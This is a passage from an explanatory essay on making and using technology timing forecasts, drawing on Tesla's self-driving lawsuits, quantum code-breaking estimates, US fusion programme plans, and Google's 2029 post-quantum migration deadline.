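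Shareholders sued again in 2023, this time claiming in *Lamontagne v. Tesla* that Musk and the company had misled them about how safe Tesla's self-driving technology was and how soon it would work. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed their complaint in September 2024. She treated some of the statements as protected claims about the future, and found that the shareholders had not adequately shown that the others were false or that the defendants knew they were false.

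The desirability bias is legally important because the law requires actual knowledge that a forecast was false. An executive who believes, because he hopes so, that the cars will drive themselves next year does not have that knowledge, so he is better protected than a colleague who says the same thing while doubting it. The rule is sensible for deciding who committed fraud, but a company's win in such a case does not show that its dates were reasonable. Companies can benefit from this, since investors may buy shares because they heard a forecast, and the company can later point out that it announced only an objective, with warnings.

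Tesla has had less success against its customers, who sued under consumer law, where the safe harbour for shareholder suits does not apply. They relied heavily on the company's statement in October 2016 that every new car had the hardware it needed for full self-driving. That was a claim about the car as sold, although nobody could test it fully until the software existed. In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed them to proceed with claims based on this statement and on the promised drive across the country. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for full self-driving. That August, Lin ruled that California customers who had bought the package could sue as a group, because a court could decide for all of them at once whether their cars had the right hardware.

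## How can a timing forecast be made useful, and what can be done without one?

Tesla's shareholders and customers argued in court about what the company's dates had meant. People who rely on a date can avoid some of that trouble by asking the speaker for a checkable forecast before they act. If nobody can give them one, they may still be able to decide, because some decisions depend more on the consequences of being late than on the most likely date.

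### From "ten years or so" to a checkable forecast

Suppose the engineer's machine is a code-breaking quantum computer, and she says, "This will be here in ten years or so." Nobody could score that forecast, because "this" might mean a laboratory demonstration or a machine that spies use every day, and "or so" could cover an error of five years. A colleague can get a better forecast by asking her five questions.

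| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as arrival? | A quantum computer factors a 2048-bit RSA number within a month. Someone outside the team chooses the number. |
| Who decides? | Three cryptographers whom she and her colleague name now. They count only results that the machine's owner has made public. |
| By when? | 10% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2036, 90% by the end of 2060. |
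| On what conditions? | None. Her figures already allow for funding cuts and other setbacks. |
| What news would change the dates? | If anyone runs a million operations on a hundred error-corrected qubits by the end of 2028, her median moves to about 2033. If nobody has done it by the end of 2032, her median moves to 2042 or later. |

Her second answer does not cover a machine that an intelligence agency keeps secret, because the judges would not know about it. People with secrets to protect worry most about such a machine, so they would need a separate forecast for it.

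The colleague can score her by applying the squared-error rule to each of her three dates and averaging the results. A lower score is better. The table compares her with a rival who is certain the machine will arrive between 2030 and 2036.

| Machine arrives in | Engineer's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 2034 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 2045 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2065 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

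If the engineer's probabilities are right, she can expect a score of 0.14 and her rival 0.23. But the rival gets the better score if the machine arrives in 2034, so the colleague cannot tell from one machine who forecasts better. He may also have to wait until 2060 for the full score. If he wants evidence sooner, he can ask the engineer for probabilities on nearer milestones, such as the million operations.

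### Revising the forecast

The engineer's dates should move later as years pass without the machine, even if she hears no other news. If 2029 ends without it, her median moves from 2036 to about 2037. If 2036 ends without it, her median moves to about 2045. She could therefore say "ten years" in 2026 and "nine years" in 2036 and still be using the same probability curve.

To look for evidence that revising forecasts helps, Jeffrey Lerner and two colleagues reviewed early forecasts by ECRI, a US non-profit that assesses medical technology. The forecasts covered four technologies, including robot-assisted cancer surgery and a heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel. ECRI Institute (2015) reported that 15 of the 20 predictions still looked sound several years later. All five errors concerned two technologies whose prospects depended more on things that change over time, and Lerner's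 team concluded that frequent revision could improve accuracy. This evidence is weak because the institute marked its own work, used its own later forecasts as the answers, and did not compare forecasts it revised often with ones it left alone.

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while weaker ones made rare, large changes or repeated their first answer. Frequent revisers also knew more about the subject, so revising may not have caused their accuracy. However, Scientific American describes a randomised test in which about half the forecasters received an hour of training. The trained forecasters then revised in smaller, more frequent steps and were more accurate than the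 rest, though the training may have helped them in other ways too. Someone predicting when a machine will be built decades from now will also have less news to work with than someone following an election.

### What cannot happen in two years?

Experts who will not put probabilities on dates may still answer a narrower question. In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two panelists answered, more tentatively than the panel had spoken about AGI.

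One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was about Winograd schemas, which test language understanding with questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program can't find the answer from grammar alone. Programs at the time got 50–60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The panellist felt quite confident that no technique would reach 80–90% within two years.

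Within about six weeks of the conference, researchers had submitted a paper reporting up to 70%. The prediction still came true, but only narrowly, because language models passed 90% in 2019, soon after the two years ended. No one had built a robot that people would trust with their dishes within the two years either. Both answers were therefore right, and anyone could check them after two years instead of thirty.

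Anyone who answers this question is saying what would surprise them in the near future. Yudkowsky also drew a stronger conclusion from the panellists' silence. He thinks they had been talking about AGI without consulting any model of progress. In his view, anyone who knows enough to say what will be impossible in ten years should have a list of easier things that will be impossible in two.

The silence may have had other causes. Naming the "least impressive" feat that will stay out of reach requires judging exactly where the limit of what is possible lies, which is harder than judging something far beyond it. A running coach can be sure that nobody will run a mile in two minutes by 2036 and still struggle to name the slowest time that will stay out of reach until 2028. The panellists were also speaking in public, and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, was in the room. Yudkowsky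 jokes that Hassabis would have set his researchers to work on anything too easy.

### A date for each budget

Another way to find out what experts believe is to ask how the date depends on something the questioner controls, such as money. For example, the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five levels of effort and estimated when each would lead to a working demonstration fusion power plant.

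| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary level | "might never be built" | no total |
| Moderate growth | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | about 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Moderate growth would have cost slightly more in total than the two faster programmes, because the government would have paid running costs for more years. But the faster programmes needed much more money each year. The date also depended on how well the physics experiments went. On the aggressive budget, the planners' date for a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot gas in a magnetic field, ranged from 1995 if they went well to 2005 if they went badly.

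*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) recounts how the government chose a slower and cheaper pace. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration plant, but it never appropriated the money the law authorised. Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that prepared the 1976 plan, writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) that the country never built another major test facility after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. Between 1995 and 1997, Congress cut the annual fusion budget from $365 million to $225 million.

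The planners wrote only that a useful fusion plant "might never" exist if funding stayed low, but people now remember the plan mainly through a graph of its funding curves. LastTechAge's *The MFTF-B story* (2013) explains that someone added a flat line to the graph for the 1978 level of funding, with the message "fusion never". The blog all-geo repeats "Fusion Never" as the official projection for about $1 billion a year, and the interviewer in Idea Machines' *Fusion, Planning, Programs, and Politics with Stephen Dean* praises the planners for accurately predicting that low funding would never produce a useful plant.

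That praise is too generous. Nobody can score the dates from 1990 to 2005, because the government never met their conditions, and "might never" is compatible with any outcome. Some evidence suggests the planners would have been late even with the money. In 1979, near the end of a decade of rising budgets, Congress's auditors at the GAO reported that technical problems had delayed milestones and that past predictions had been too optimistic about breakeven, when a fusion reaction releases as much energy as it takes to start. The Princeton machine did get its funding, but it produced its first hot gas in December 1982, although the planners had expected it to start in mid-1981.

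### Where fusion dates stand in 2026

Current fusion dates run from 2027 to the 2060s, partly because they refer to different milestones.

| Milestone | Date | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems switches on its test machine | late 2027 | the company |
| Helion's first power plant begins "initial operations" | 2028 | the company |
| Helion's plant reaches full power | 2029 or 2030 at the earliest | a Helion executive |
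| Commonwealth's plant supplies the US grid | early 2030s | its chief executive |
| Commercial plants based on ITER, the international project in France | 2060s at the earliest | European fusion researchers |

The Commonwealth dates come from CNN's *This company says nuclear fusion could finally power the grid and soon* and IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026), and the ITER date comes from TecnoAndroid's *Fusione nucleare, Helion venderà energia a Microsoft già nel 2028*. Milestones are easy to confuse. In the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026), Commonwealth's marketing chief calls it a myth that fusion is always thirty years away and says it is "actually two years away". He meant the test machine, which will not generate electricity.

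Helion has kept the 2028 date for its fusion plant but changed the milestone. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company removed from its website a prediction that the plant would start producing electricity by then, and now promises "initial operations" that year without defining them. Helion had also expected its earlier prototype to show net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It now aims only to show that the prototype can turn some fusion energy into electricity, and says the term "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion. Neuhauser replies that the term is common and has a specific meaning.

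Helion's contract with Microsoft requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028, or the company will owe penalties. It is unclear whether the plant must supply any power by then. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told The Spokesman-Review that the work was on track, but added, "But I worry about it" (*Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*).

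### Comparing a schedule with past projects

People who plan a project tend to leave out the delays they cannot foresee. They can correct for this by checking how long similar projects took. Suppose the engineer's team plans to finish the machine in five years, by 2031. She finds nine similar earlier machines and divides the time each finished one took by the time its builders had planned. The ratios for the eight finished machines are 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.1 and 4.8, and the ninth was abandoned. If she counts the abandoned machine as the longest delay, the middle ratio is 2.0, so she doubles the five years and gets 2036.

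Fusion's history shows how large the correction can be. Rowberg reports that in 1967 the US Atomic Energy Commission aimed to demonstrate the feasibility of fusion within ten or eleven years. Dean writes that the largest machines had come close to breakeven by about the mid-1990s. That took roughly 28 years, or 2.7 times as long as planned. In 1980, Congress allowed twenty years for a demonstration plant. Multiplying that by 2.7 gives a date in the early 2030s. That date may also be wrong, but the original date of 2000 passed without a plant.

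Budget cuts caused part of that delay, which is a reason to use the comparison, because anyone planning a long public project should expect a cut at some point, even without knowing when. The more serious difficulty is choosing what to compare. One national programme is a tiny sample, and today's fusion companies can say that they have stronger magnets and private money. But almost every team can find some way its project differs from the others, so the engineer should choose her comparison group before she looks up how long those projects took.

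The fusion record shows that schedules were too short, but one case does not show how well this method of correcting them would have worked in general. Todd's advice to read an AI leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months is the same kind of correction, and he also worked it out after seeing the results.

### Deciding without a date

A forecast does not have to be accurate to succeed, according to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), and nobody can know beforehand whether it is. For people who protect secrets, the mathematician Michele Mosca, who ran the survey of quantum experts with Piani, proposed a rule that compares three lengths of time. They should act now if

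*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years a secret must last, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists.

Suppose an agency's files must stay secret for seven years, and replacing its encryption would take five. If the agency starts in 2026, it will still be sending some files under the old encryption in 2031, and those must stay secret until 2038. If the machine arrives before then, an adversary who has copied those files can read them while they must still be secret. The table applies the rule to the three dates in the engineer's forecast.

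| Machine arrives in | *z* | Is 12 greater than *z*? | Position of an agency that starts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 years | yes | nine years too late |
| 2036 | 10 years | yes | two years too late |
| 2060 | 34 years | no | could have waited 22 years |

Nobody knows *z*, but the agency can apply the rule using only the chance that *z* is less than twelve years. On the engineer's curve, that chance is about 58%. The agency can then see how much its own choices matter.

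| Agency's plan | Last exposed files must stay secret until | Chance that the machine arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, finish in two years | 2035 | 46% |
| Start now, finish in five years | 2038 | 58% |
| Wait five years, then take five | 2043 | 71% |

A file that an adversary copies today must stay secret until 2033, and there is a 35% chance that the machine arrives before then. A later replacement cannot reduce that risk.

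The calculation is different for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. EFF's *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) explains that nobody can forge one until the machine exists. For signatures, *x* is therefore close to zero, and the agency only has to finish before the machine arrives. If the agency takes five years, it has about a 23% chance of being too late.

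### Google's deadline

On 25 March 2026 Google announced that it would finish replacing its encryption that is vulnerable to quantum computers by 2029. Two of its security specialists, Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg, wrote the announcement (*Google Just Drew a Line in the Sand*, 2026). The US National Security Agency was aiming for 2031 and other agencies for 2035, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Aggressively Targets 2029 to Migrate Fully to PQC* (2026). Google cited better hardware, better error correction and lower estimates of the quantum computer needed to break codes. It also wanted to set an example with an ambitious date, and it gave digital signatures higher priority.

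Google did not say when it expected the machine. A company can choose an early deadline even if it thinks the deadline will probably prove unnecessary. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that the machine will arrive between 2029 and 2035. Finishing by 2029 instead of 2035 would cost an extra $200 million, and being unprotected when the machine arrives would cost $10 billion. The earlier deadline is worth the money because it avoids an expected loss of $500 million, which is 5% of $10 billion.

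Observers still looked for a forecast in Google's decision. The internet company Cloudflare took the new priority for signatures as a sign that Google was concerned the machine could arrive as soon as 2030. That may be right, but people can be concerned about something they think has a 5% chance of happening. Aaronson was more careful, telling Semafor that "it would be wise" to switch by 2029 because such machines could plausibly exist by then.

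### An engineer's reasoning and a cryptographer's odds

Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, reaches the same conclusion without trying to predict when the machine will arrive. He admits that he does not understand all the physics, but his job is to assess risks for the people who use his software. He thinks the question for them is whether anyone can be sure that the machine will *not* exist in 2030. Given what specialists are saying, he does not see how an outsider could put the chance that it will exist by then below 1%.

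Cryptographers normally demand far better odds than that. Valsorda recalls a reviewer who objected, he thinks correctly, to a design that gave an attacker about one chance in 537 million after an enormous amount of computing. By that standard, even a 1% chance of a code-breaking machine is too high. He accepts that the warnings may look wrong in ten years.

His argument supports acting early, but it adds no new evidence about when the machine will be built. He relies on Google's deadline and Aaronson's warnings, and Aaronson relies on hardware specialists.

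In 2023 slides for the Federal Reserve, which Bernstein (2026) later recalled, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein estimated a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one would do so by 2032. He also warned that people often ignore improvements in algorithms. Estimates of the qubits needed fell sharply three years later, which supported his warning.

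Bernstein's dates are much earlier than those of the experts Mosca and Piani surveyed. If nobody has publicly broken RSA-2048 by the end of 2032, he will get the same score for that forecast as someone who tossed a coin. His forecast about a secret machine may never get a score, though it matters more to anyone deciding when to replace encryption.

### The case for waiting

Replacing encryption early has its own drawbacks and risks. A few months before his April post, Valsorda drafted an article arguing that people should adopt the new methods of agreeing on secret keys at once but take several years over signatures. The new signatures are much larger, and engineers had designed their systems for small ones. He dropped the article when 2029 replaced 2035 as the date to work towards. Engineers will now have to force the larger signatures into those systems.

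Moving quickly also means giving up a safeguard. Engineers can require an old signature and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. Valsorda now advises against this in most cases because it would take too long to arrange. If someone then finds a way to break the new signatures with an ordinary computer, systems without the old signatures will have no backup.

That has happened to a newer method before. In the reader discussion *A cryptography engineer's perspective on quantum computing timelines*, one commenter points to SIDH, a proposed defence against quantum computers that researchers broke with an ordinary computer. The commenter also thinks cryptographers have studied the new mathematics less than the old. Valsorda answers that the National Security Agency trusts the mathematics behind the replacements to protect top-secret material, and that this mathematics is older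 now than elliptic-curve cryptography was when people first adopted it.

Some equipment cannot be changed quickly, however much is spent. Intel and AMD processors contain protected areas that rely on keys built into the hardware, and Valsorda has heard of no progress in replacing them. Encryption in which both sides already share a secret key doesn't need replacing, because it is safe from any quantum attack now foreseen. Valsorda complains that rules requiring longer keys for it distract people from the urgent work.

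Waiting makes most sense for an organisation with short-lived secrets and systems it can replace quickly. If its messages matter for only a day and it needs one year to switch, it needs about a year's warning. On the engineer's curve, the chance that the machine arrives in the first year is under 1%, so the organisation could wait and ask again. But that chance rises to about 4% in the second year and 6% in the third, and the organisation may get no warning if the first machine is secret. Meanwhile, it can do work that is useful whatever the date, such as listing where it uses vulnerable encryption and buying only equipment it can update.
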